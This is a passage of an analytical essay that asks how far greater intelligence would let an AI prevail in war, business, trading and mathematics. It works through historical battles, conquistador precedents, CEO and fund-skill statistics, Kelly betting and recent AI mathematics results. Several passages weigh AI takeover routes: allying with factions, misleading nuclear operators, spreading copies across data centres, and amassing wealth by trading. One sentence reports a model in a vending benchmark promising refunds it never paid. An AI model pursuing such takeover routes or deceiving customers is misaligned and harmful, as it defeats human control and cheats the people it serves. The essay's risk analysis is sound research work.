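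Even with daily records of two of the largest battles of the Second World War, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, none of which established the square law.

MacKay thinks this poor fit is to be expected, since nobody keeps good records during constant slaughter at close quarters, and good records tend to describe a series of small fights. Small forces that expect to lose will also usually retreat if they can, so those that appear in the records are more likely to have had some other advantage. The poor fit therefore doesn't show that numbers matter little. The ninefold requirement applies to a fight in the open against everyone at once, which a competent outnumbered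 commander would try to avoid.

### How much better one army has been than another

The military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure the quality of armies directly. He worked out how strong each side should have been, given its numbers, weapons and position, and compared this with how well it did. In Dupuy (1997), *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, the measure is

effectiveness = actual power ratio / expected power ratio

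At Antietam in 1862, Robert E. Lee had 39,000 men against George McClellan's 89,000. Dupuy put the expected ratio at 0.71 after allowing for Lee's defensive position. Lee held the battlefield, and Dupuy scored the actual ratio at 1.16, which gives an effectiveness of 1.63. He considered the soldiers on both sides equally good, so he credited the whole difference to the generals.

| More effective side | Estimated effectiveness | Result |
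|---|---|---|
| Germany against the Western Allies, 1943–45 | 1.2 | lost the war |
| Lee against McClellan, 1862 | 1.63 | held the battlefield |
| Israel against Egypt, 1967 | 1.75 | won |
| Israel against Egypt, 1973 | 1.98 | near stalemate |
| Germany against the Soviet Union at Kursk, 1943 | 2.4 | lost the battle |
| Britain against Argentina on land, 1982 | probably 2.5–4.0 | won |

The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019) quotes the two Israeli figures from an earlier book by Dupuy. The table covers only a few wars, but in none of them was one side close to nine times as good as the other.

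The Germans lost at Kursk despite such an advantage. In one part of the battle, 100 German soldiers inflicted 4.6 times as many casualties a day as 100 Soviet soldiers did. Under the square law, that would offset being outnumbered by about 2.2 to one. According to Dupuy, the Germans lost because they had no reserve comparable to the fresh army group the Soviets could send in. The Soviet force facing them started with about 1,100 tanks and received about 3,000 more during the fighting.

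Dupuy's figures are crude because his measure of quality includes the effects of everything his model leaves out, including luck. A single battle such as Antietam is also weak evidence of how good a general was. But simple counts of losses do support his view of the Eastern Front. The Dupuy Institute found that when the Soviets attacked at roughly even numbers, they lost nearly five men for every German lost. When the Germans attacked at similar odds, the Soviets lost about two and a half men for every German.

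### The battles of 1991

The 1991 Gulf War was one of the most lopsided large wars of modern times. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, a coalition led by the United States sent 795,000 troops against an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands. The coalition destroyed that army in six weeks and lost 240 people. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, tried to explain why the coalition's losses were so low.

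His main case is a tank battle fought in a sandstorm on 26 February, known as 73 Easting after a line on the map. American cavalry with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a larger force from Iraq's elite Republican Guard in prepared positions. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argues that America's much better technology cannot fully explain its low losses against the Iraqis. US Marines in tanks from the 1960s also suffered very few losses. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks almost always beats visiting units that have modern American tanks. A gap in skill cannot fully explain the low losses either, because earlier armies faced opponents about as inept as the Iraqis and lost at least ten times as large a share of their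 men.

Biddle argues that each advantage multiplied the other. The Iraqis made elementary mistakes in force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles marked the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away and did not stop shells. Their outposts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, the crews had also learned to stay out of their tanks, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

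Analysts had rebuilt the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, so they could refight it with one thing changed at a time.

| Iraqi mistakes | American side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| poor positions, no warning | as in the real battle | 2 |
| poor positions only | as in the real battle | about 2 |
| no warning only | as in the real battle | 5 |
| neither | as in the real battle | almost 50 |
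| poor positions, no warning | no heat-sensing gunsights | 16 |
| poor positions only | no heat-sensing gunsights | 39 |
| poor positions, no warning | no such gunsights or control of the air | 40 |
| poor positions, no warning | less skilful advance | more than 25 |

These results give some support to both sides of the debate about headroom. A defender who made neither mistake cancelled most of the value of the American advantage, much as the chess players who beat Leela in slow games won by making very few errors. Biddle concludes that new technology has done little to change wars between equally skilled armies. But either mistake alone was nearly as disastrous as both. An attacker with much better weapons can therefore win without a brilliant plan if the defender falls short of near perfection and the attacker has the skill to exploit the mistakes.

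The simulation tested only two of the many Iraqi mistakes, and in only one battle. Dupuy instead thought that better training and dedication were the main reason for the margin, and that American forces would have won easily even without the air campaign. He also pointed to Vietnam, where the United States arguably won all the battles and still lost the war.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

All these armies belonged to states, and a hostile AI might begin with far less than a state has. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for AI Impacts, looked for precedents in the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. He was arguing against the idea that taking over the world requires first having more power than everyone else combined.

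Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took its emperor hostage, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses. He came back the next year and took it. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed its emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

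Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with moderately better technology, strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors he studied knew little about the places they were invading and spent much of their time fighting one another. He suggests that an AI might likewise be able to do the same without godlike powers.

The first difficulty with using Cortés as an example of skill beating numbers is that he had many local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. About 99 percent of his army was local, so the two sides may have been about equal in numbers. The Spanish did not overcome odds of hundreds to one by fighting better, and under Lanchester's laws they could not have done so.

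This objection both weakens and supports the argument about AI. Cortés gained his numbers through diplomacy, by joining peoples who already resented Aztec rule. In the game of Diplomacy, rivals may unite against whoever is strongest, and Cortés put himself among those uniting against the Aztecs. He and his successors then broke the treaties and ruled their former allies too. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, where a human faction with AI advisers wins a conflict and the advisers end up in charge.

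Critics also replied that European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped in both cases. But he notes that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, struck his allies too, and left him facing a huge army of determined defenders. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso is a weaker precedent in that he wanted to control ports rather than whole empires.

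Kokotajlo defends his choice of cases by arguing that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says he found Afonso by looking for a third example he expected to exist. That search was a fair test of whether such conquests clustered in that period, but it doesn't measure how often small expeditions succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Even in Peru, Inca rebels later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

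The conquests show that a takeover does not always require superior resources at the start, but they are much weaker evidence about intelligence. Kokotajlo attributes the Europeans' better judgement to experience, since Pizarro could copy Cortés and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, while their victims had never met such invaders. He suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same advantage, but none of the three cases tests that.

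### Machines at the controls

In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which a program from the small company Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 fighter against a human pilot with the call sign Banger. The program won all five dogfights, and Banger never hit it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

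The conditions favoured the program. The aircraft had only guns, so the fight was at close range, where reactions matter most. The program obeyed the F-16's physical limits but not the safety rules that shape a pilot's habits, such as never passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. According to Aviation Today (2020), it also had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Banger survived longer each round as he dropped his usual habits and studied how the program flew, so part of the gap came from unfamiliarity. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency's programme manager called the contest a "limited environment".

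Drone racing provided a test with real aircraft in June 2022, when Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a course that both sides had practised. Swift used its own camera and onboard computer, and it flew the fastest race. But a score of 60 percent is a lead of only about 70 Elo points, and a drone no better than its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The margin isn't directly comparable with the one in dogfighting, because flying through gates is a different task.

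Both machines won by handling one aircraft faster and more precisely than a person could. AlphaStar had the same kind of advantage in its StarCraft II battles, and it can matter a great deal in war. Dupuy thought control of the air helped Israel at least as much in 1967 as its ground troops' better performance, and the bombing of Iraq led crews to abandon tanks that the bombs had not hit. But neither test required the machine to decide where to fight or what to fight for. DARPA imagined an AI flying the aircraft while the human pilot acted as a "battle manager" for several of them.

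### Machines in command

A machine's skill at command is much harder to measure than its skill in a dogfight, which has a winner within minutes. A war plan can't be tested directly without fighting the war, so militaries that try out AI on staff planning and in wargames rely on officers or simulations to evaluate its plans.

The forecasts made before the 1991 war give reason to doubt such judges. Leading scholars used the best methods available, but every published prediction of coalition casualties was too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. A program that trains in a faulty simulation may also learn to exploit the faults, a possibility The Next Web (2020) raised about the dogfights. A high score in a wargame is therefore some evidence of planning ability, but it cannot show how large the advantage would be in a war.

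Comparing human generals gives a rough idea of what better command is worth. If Dupuy was right about Antietam, Lee's generalship made each of his soldiers worth 1.6 of McClellan's. Dupuy gave Lee an even larger advantage over Joseph Hooker at Chancellorsville, 10 to 5 on his scale. Both comparisons are between a very good general and a poor one, so they don't show how much better than Lee a commander could be.

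A machine could plausibly coordinate forces better than a human commander, whose subordinates see only part of the battle and receive orders late. A system that directed thousands of drones at once could gather them against one enemy group, destroy it and move on before the others arrived, which is how the smaller force in MacKay's example wins. The gain would depend on finding the enemy and keeping radio links open despite jamming. It would also be limited by how fast the forces can move, although drones in the air can act on a new order almost at once. *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that speed without judgement creates strategic risk.

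### What new weapons did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some support for the sceptics. Drones cause about 80 percent of casualties there, according to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, yet neither army has been able to use them to win quickly. Bolton and Nagl report in *Innovation and Adaptation* that the fighting in 2024 gained very little territory and caused the heaviest losses in Europe since the Second World War.

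Both sides in Ukraine adapted to the new weapons. *Back In the Trenches* (JL, 2023) quotes Biddle's comparison of tank losses. By 2023 Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of the tanks they started with. In 1944 alone, Germany lost 122 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year, which was possible because factories kept replacing them. Biddle argued that countermeasures such as changes in behaviour had cancelled much of the new weapons' effect. His figures come from the first year and a half of the war, so they don't cover the later growth in drone use. However, the front still moved little in 2024.

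An advantage in weapons is decisive if the war ends before the other side catches up. Iraq could not counter American gunsights in the six weeks that the 1991 war lasted, whereas Ukraine and Russia could copy each other's methods within months. A machine that kept inventing new weapons faster than its enemies could copy them would be closer to the American position in 1991. Whether AI could invent that fast depends more on science and engineering than on generalship.

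Uncertainty also deters attackers who think they are ahead. *Ukraine and the New Way of War* (Lissner and Warden, 2026) recalls that many analysts expected Russia's 2022 invasion to be short and devastating for Ukraine. It became a long war with heavy losses for both countries. A country rarely gets to repeat a war for its survival, so a commander with a 60 percent chance of winning is taking an enormous gamble. Within a war, though, small advantages can build up over many battles. Under the square law, a force only 10 percent more effective than an equally large enemy would have 30 percent of its units left when the enemy had none. Supplies, reinforcements and retreats usually interrupt this process long before that, as Soviet reserves did at Kursk.

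Nuclear weapons set a harder limit, because a country that is losing can still destroy the winner's cities. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 missiles before any can be launched, and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each missile. Better planning could raise the odds, but submarines at sea are hard to find, and nobody can rehearse the attack.

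An AI might not need to attack the missiles if it could mislead the people who control them or break into their communications. It might also be harder to deter than a state, because it would have no cities to threaten. If its copies ran in data centres around the world, the countries threatening it might have to bomb data centres on their own territory.

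## Business and financial markets

Companies compete every day and traders can place thousands of bets a year, so business offers many more results to learn from than war does. Barak and Edelman also draw on business for their main evidence that intelligence helps little in long-range decisions. They compare Swedish chief executives with other professionals using scores from the army tests that nearly all men took at 18 or 19, the same tests they use for politicians.

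*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the figures and linked the tests to the men's later careers. Each man received a cognitive score from a written test. Psychologists then interviewed those with average or better results and rated their potential as leaders, looking for qualities such as perseverance and emotional stability. On the cognitive scale, 5 is the middle and each point is half a standard deviation.

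| Occupation | Cognitive score (1–9) | Leadership score (1–9) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

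The heads of the largest firms average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, higher than about 80 percent of men. Doctors average about 1.2, higher than 88 percent, but earn only a third as much as these executives. Barak and Edelman argue, as they do about politicians, that if intelligence were the key to jobs with long time horizons, those jobs would go to people in the top 0.1 percent.

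Everyone in the top 4 percent scores 9, so the test cannot distinguish the top 0.1 percent from the rest of that group. That hardly matters here, since an average of 6.7 is well below the limit. Barak and Edelman's sorting of the jobs is more doubtful. A reader of their essay pointed out that mathematicians may follow a plan for decades, while many companies care mostly about the next quarter.

### Why companies don't simply hire the cleverest people

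Companies look for qualities besides intelligence. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the army's records on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The typical head of a company with at least $1.3 billion in assets had a higher cognitive score than 83 percent of men and a higher rating from army psychologists than 92 percent. He was also taller than 74 percent, and an extra centimetre of height helped about as much as an extra IQ point. In predicting who became a chief executive, the psychologists' rating had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent.

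When companies select strictly on several qualities at once, the people they choose may be only moderately above average in each. Suppose that companies picked their leaders from the top 0.1 percent of men in overall suitability. Those leaders would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. In any single quality they would average

3.4 × r

where r is the correlation between that quality and suitability. If r is 0.25 for cognitive ability, the result is 0.85, the same as in the Swedish data. The data therefore fit a world in which companies choose very carefully and treat intelligence as one useful quality among several. They don't fit a world in which intelligence is nearly all that matters.

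People who excel at everything are rare, so a company may have to accept a less intelligent leader to get a more persistent one. An AI system might not require this trade-off, because it could be both very intelligent and very persistent.

Barak and Edelman's argument from high pay is that companies would already hire cleverer leaders if it helped. This assumes that companies can tell who would do the job best. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices moved when chief executives died. They concluded that chief executives matter but that many of them reduce the value of their companies. The price movements predicted later changes in performance, so investors seem to have known which leaders were bad. For every head of a large company, Adams and colleagues found more than 100 men in lower management who had a better combination of the three traits than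 the typical large-company head. Some of those men may have lacked other qualities that the job needs, but others may have been overlooked or unlucky.

High pay doesn't show that chief executives are exceptionally able, either. Adams and colleagues estimate that the heads of large companies earn about twelve times as much as the general population, and that the three traits account for only a tenth of this premium. One theory is that a slightly better leader is worth a lot to a large company because a tiny improvement affects so much money. It also implies that a company would gain little by replacing its chief executive with a much higher-ranked one, which supports Barak and Edelman's view that the best human leaders are all about equally good.

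Studies differ on whether average cognitive ability keeps rising with income among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. But *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found no such plateau in similar data on several hundred thousand Finnish men. The link between ability and earnings became steeper near the top, and Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed.

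Grace's figures on IQ and income are compatible with either result, because they compare people with an IQ of 130 to the average and don't cover the very top.

All these comparisons are between humans, who may differ very little in their ability to plan. Several readers made this objection to Barak and Edelman's essay. If the best human planner is only slightly better than an average one, luck and other qualities will decide who does well, even if a far better planner could beat them all. In the persuasion experiments, elite debaters differed little from one another, yet the AI was clearly ahead of them. People differ a great deal at chess, as Grace points out, but nobody knows whether that is true of running a company. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI chief executive might have superhuman intuition it couldn't explain. They say only that no AI success up to 2022 supported the idea.

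### How much of a company's success is luck

The same person can succeed at one company and fail at another. Barak and Edelman give the example of Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT. To separate leadership from circumstances, researchers have compared many companies over many years. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns. They divide the variation in returns among the calendar year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. One typical study attributed 13.4 percent of the variation to chief executives and left about 52 percent unexplained.

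Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that variance decomposition counts luck as part of chief executives' effect on company performance. Few of them serve long enough for good and bad years to even out, so a run of lucky years looks like skill. Fitza replaced the real returns with random numbers but kept the record of who led which company and when. The method still attributed 13.3 percent of the variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7 percent in the real data. He concluded that only 4 to 5 percent could be distinguished from chance.

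Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. They removed those who had served only one year, and random numbers then gave an apparent effect of 11.0 percent. Simple arithmetic predicts this figure. Each chief executive beyond a company's first lets the method fit one more random fluctuation, so the expected share is

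(3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348 ≈ 11%

But subtracting this entire false effect from the result for real companies removes too much, because random data are all noise, while chance and other unexplained causes made up only about half of the variation in the real returns. The false effect in the real data should therefore be about 6 percentage points, which leaves 12 of the 18 percent that Quigley and Graffin measured. Their own correction left 13 percent. A different statistical method, better suited to data in which executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave about 22 percent for the real returns and 0.1 percent for the random ones.

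Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. Luck in business often lasts for years, which random numbers drawn afresh each year don't capture. A rise in the oil price, for example, can help an oil company throughout a chief executive's term. A later study of a much larger sample, listed in FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, broadly confirmed that the measured effect is high, but a larger sample doesn't remove luck that lasts as long as a chief executive's term.

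Even a small share of the variation can be worth a lot of money. If chief executives account for a share s of a total variance V, one who is a standard deviation better than average raises the yearly return by

√(s × V)

In Quigley and Graffin's data, V is about 63 and the average return is 4.6 percent. If leaders account for 22 percent of V, as Quigley and Graffin estimate, the better leader adds 3.7 percentage points a year. If leaders account for about 4 percent, as Fitza first estimated, the gain is still 1.6 points, or $160 million a year for a company with assets of $10 billion.

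Studying chief executives' unexpected absences avoids some of these statistical problems. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, found that profitability and investment changed significantly when a chief executive was in hospital, but not in the same way when other senior managers were. Their data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, according to INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school. This shows that a chief executive's presence matters, but it doesn't measure how much a better one would add.

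### Unclaimed profits in Indian textile mills

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested the effect of management on textile plants in India. They gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large firms and compared them with other plants. The consultants helped managers adopt ordinary practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and holding daily meetings. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants.

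The Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third and yearly profits rose by about $325,000. At the normal price of around $250,000, the consulting would have paid for itself in about nine months. The firms had not bought it because they didn't know how much it would help. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, managers apparently did not expect the simple practices to raise profits, and had often never heard of the less common ones. Competition had not driven the badly run firms out of business either.

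These results weaken the argument that companies would already have hired cleverer leaders if that were profitable, since these firms had missed out on large profits for years. But the improvement came from methods that well-run factories already used, so it doesn't show that anyone could outperform the best human managers. AI could bring such methods to millions of firms cheaply, though a rival that already used them would be much harder to beat. In the world with little headroom that Grace describes, better commercial decisions add only some extra value, because most products already do most of what they could.

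### Skill and luck among investment funds

Finance gives a more exact measure of skill, because every fund's returns can be compared with the market's. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied American share funds from 1984 to 2006. They simulated thousands of histories in which no manager had any skill, and checked whether the returns of the best and worst real funds were more extreme than luck alone would produce.

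Few funds showed enough skill to cover their costs, but before fees the real results were somewhat more spread out than the simulated ones. Fama and French estimated that true skill varied among funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. If luck typically moves a fund's yearly result by 5 points, a fund with 1.25 points of extra skill beats its benchmark in about 60 percent of single years and just under 79 percent of ten-year periods. An investor could easily pick the wrong fund even after studying a decade of results.

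Fund managers may be skilled even when their skill adds little to returns. Professionals mostly trade with one another, and before costs, one investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it. If all of them became twice as good at valuing companies, prices would become more accurate, but the average fund would still earn no more than the market. Fund returns therefore measure how much better a manager is than other investors, rather than how much room there is above human ability.

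At least one fund has far outperformed other investors. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which trades by computer using patterns found in past data, earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Its total trading profits exceeded $100 billion. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, said it was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. If trades were independent and each won or lost the same amount, a trader who was right that often would have a 52 percent chance of being ahead after 100 trades, 93 percent after 10,000 and over 99.9 percent after 100,000.

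The returns of Renaissance's Medallion fund show that it was possible to do much better than ordinary professional investors, but the fund earned them through large numbers of short-lived trades, where results come back quickly. That fits Barak and Edelman's claim that computers help most over short horizons. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which manage more money and hold shares for longer, have not come close to Medallion's returns.

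### How a small advantage compounds

A trader who reinvests profits can turn a modest advantage into a fortune. Suppose a contract on a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. It costs c, and the true probability of the event is p. If p is greater than c, the Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, tells the trader to stake a fraction of their wealth equal to

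(p − c) / (1 − c)

This choice makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The average growth per bet, measured as the natural logarithm of wealth, is

p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

If the contract costs $0.80 and is really worth $0.90, the rule is to stake half of the trader's money. A trader with $1,000 buys 625 contracts for $500, and ends up with $1,125 after a win or $500 after a loss. The average growth is about 3.7 percent per bet. After 100 independent bets, typically with 90 wins and 10 losses, the trader has 39 times the starting amount.

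The result still depends on luck. Replacing one win with a loss divides the final sum by 2.25, and the trader has about a 7 percent chance of losing at least 15 times, which would leave them with less than they started with. A trader who staked everything each time would almost certainly be ruined.

Overconfidence is a greater danger. The table shows the typical result for someone who believes the contract is worth $0.90 and so stakes half their money each time.

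| True probability | $1,000 typically becomes, after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 90% | $39,200 |
| 85% | $680 |
| 80% (no advantage) | $12 |

In the middle row, the trader still buys every contract for less than it is worth but loses money by betting too much. With the correct stake of a quarter, $1,000 would typically have become about $2,300. To get rich, a forecaster therefore has to know how accurate their own forecasts are.

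Growth also falls faster than the advantage. If the contract is worth $0.81 rather than $0.90, the advantage is a tenth as large, but the growth per bet is less than a hundredth as large. The trader would need about 11,600 bets, rather than 100, to multiply their money 39-fold.

### Why the money runs out

Compounding works only as long as the trader can keep buying at the same price. Suppose buying 10,000 contracts pushes the price steadily from $0.80 to $0.90, their true value. The trader pays an average of $0.85 and can expect a profit of $500. Any further contracts would cost more than they are worth, so a trader with $10 billion can expect the same $500 as one with $10,000.

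Once other traders notice that a kind of contract is usually too cheap, they buy it sooner, and the profit from buying it shrinks for everybody. To keep an advantage, a better forecaster then has to find new pricing mistakes faster than others correct the old ones.

The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a 2026 claim that illustrates both the growth and the limit. The founder of Preseen, whose system did well in the Metaculus Cup, said the system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is a 57,000-fold gain, which would take about 300 successive bets like the one above. Asked whether the system could do it again, the founder said no. A second gain of that size would have turned $2 million into $114 billion. The system had already made the easiest profits, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the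 rest.

Nobody has published an audit of this claim. If it is true, and the founder added no money along the way, luck is unlikely to explain it, because at fair prices no betting method has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its money 57,000-fold. Another company, FutureSearch, claims to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. Luck could more easily explain that, especially since founders with poor results have less reason to mention them.

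Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that Preseen's forecasts are close to perfect, or much better than those of the best people. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. As in StarCraft II, a machine can gain a lot by doing what a skilled person could do, but much faster.

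Medallion faced the same limit on a much larger scale. Renaissance stopped accepting outsiders' money and held the fund to around $10 billion by paying out profits. At 66 percent a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance evidently didn't believe its methods would work with anything like that much money.

A hostile AI could use a trading advantage to become rich, starting with very little money. A few million dollars would pay for computers and human helpers, and a few billion would pay for many more of both. But its wealth would grow more slowly long before it could buy control of a large economy, and large trades would attract regulators' and rivals' attention.

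### AI systems as traders and shopkeepers

Early public contests provided little evidence of the profits that founders describe. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six general language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained 22 percent and DeepSeek 5 percent, while the other four lost between 31 and 63 percent. Each model had only one short run and traded with heavy borrowing, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill, but the large losses suggest that the models took too much risk.

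Specialised systems have since done better at financial forecasting. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's system beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. The blogger's best guess in summer 2026 was that AI systems were very slightly better than the best people at finance and very slightly worse at everything else. Besides forecasting prices, traders also have to choose how much to bet and find someone to bet against.

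Running a business takes a wider range of skills. In spring 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800. By the end of the year, newer versions of Claude with better tools were mostly selling at a profit. Anthropic had also added a second AI system as chief executive, but this helped little. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped much more, much as simple routines had helped the Indian mills.

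Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices. In November 2025 the best model finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, partly by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The models of early 2026 were still far below that, but they were improving quickly, and much stronger ones have come out since.

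A simulated year of selling snacks is a weak test of long-range strategy, because the shopkeeper learns within days whether a price was too high. Barak and Edelman's imagined contest between an all-AI company and one led by a human with AI help would be a better test, but chance would make it slow to produce a clear result. Suppose the AI's advantage were 3.7 percentage points of return a year, the advantage that Quigley and Graffin's estimate implies for a leader one standard deviation better than average. If returns varied as much as they do in Quigley and Graffin's data, researchers would need to follow 30 to 40 pairs of similar companies for five years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage.

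## Science and technology

MIRI expects AI to win mainly through better technology, so its argument depends on how much better than humans an AI could be at science and engineering. Mathematics is the easiest science to examine because a proof is either valid or not, luck plays almost no part, and a failed attempt wastes only time.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that those in the strip all lie on its centre line. The positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

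The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the right statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had not expected a proof until about 2035.

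The proof doesn't show what AI could have done alone. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he decided which two ideas to combine and found a promising setting for them, and then Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Part of Claude's advantage was volume. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages an hour, a mathematician would need about six years of full-time work to read them. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

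OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what AI can do with little human help. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the release contained 722 papers on 372 of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

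*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI says the release fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent, which means that about 6 percent of all the problems tried were fully solved. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. One paper ruled out zeros of the zeta function in a quarter of the critical strip, while earlier mathematicians had ruled them out in only a sliver of it. OpenAI used more than its standard procedure for that paper.

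In mathematics, a researcher can discard the failures and keep the 372 successes, whereas a war plan that failed more than nine times in ten would be useless. The failures also don't establish an upper limit on ability, since some of the unsolved statements may have no proof and others may need more than a few hours of computing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, writes in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it a fairer test than a problem chosen after AI had solved it, which may just be one that happens to suit AI.

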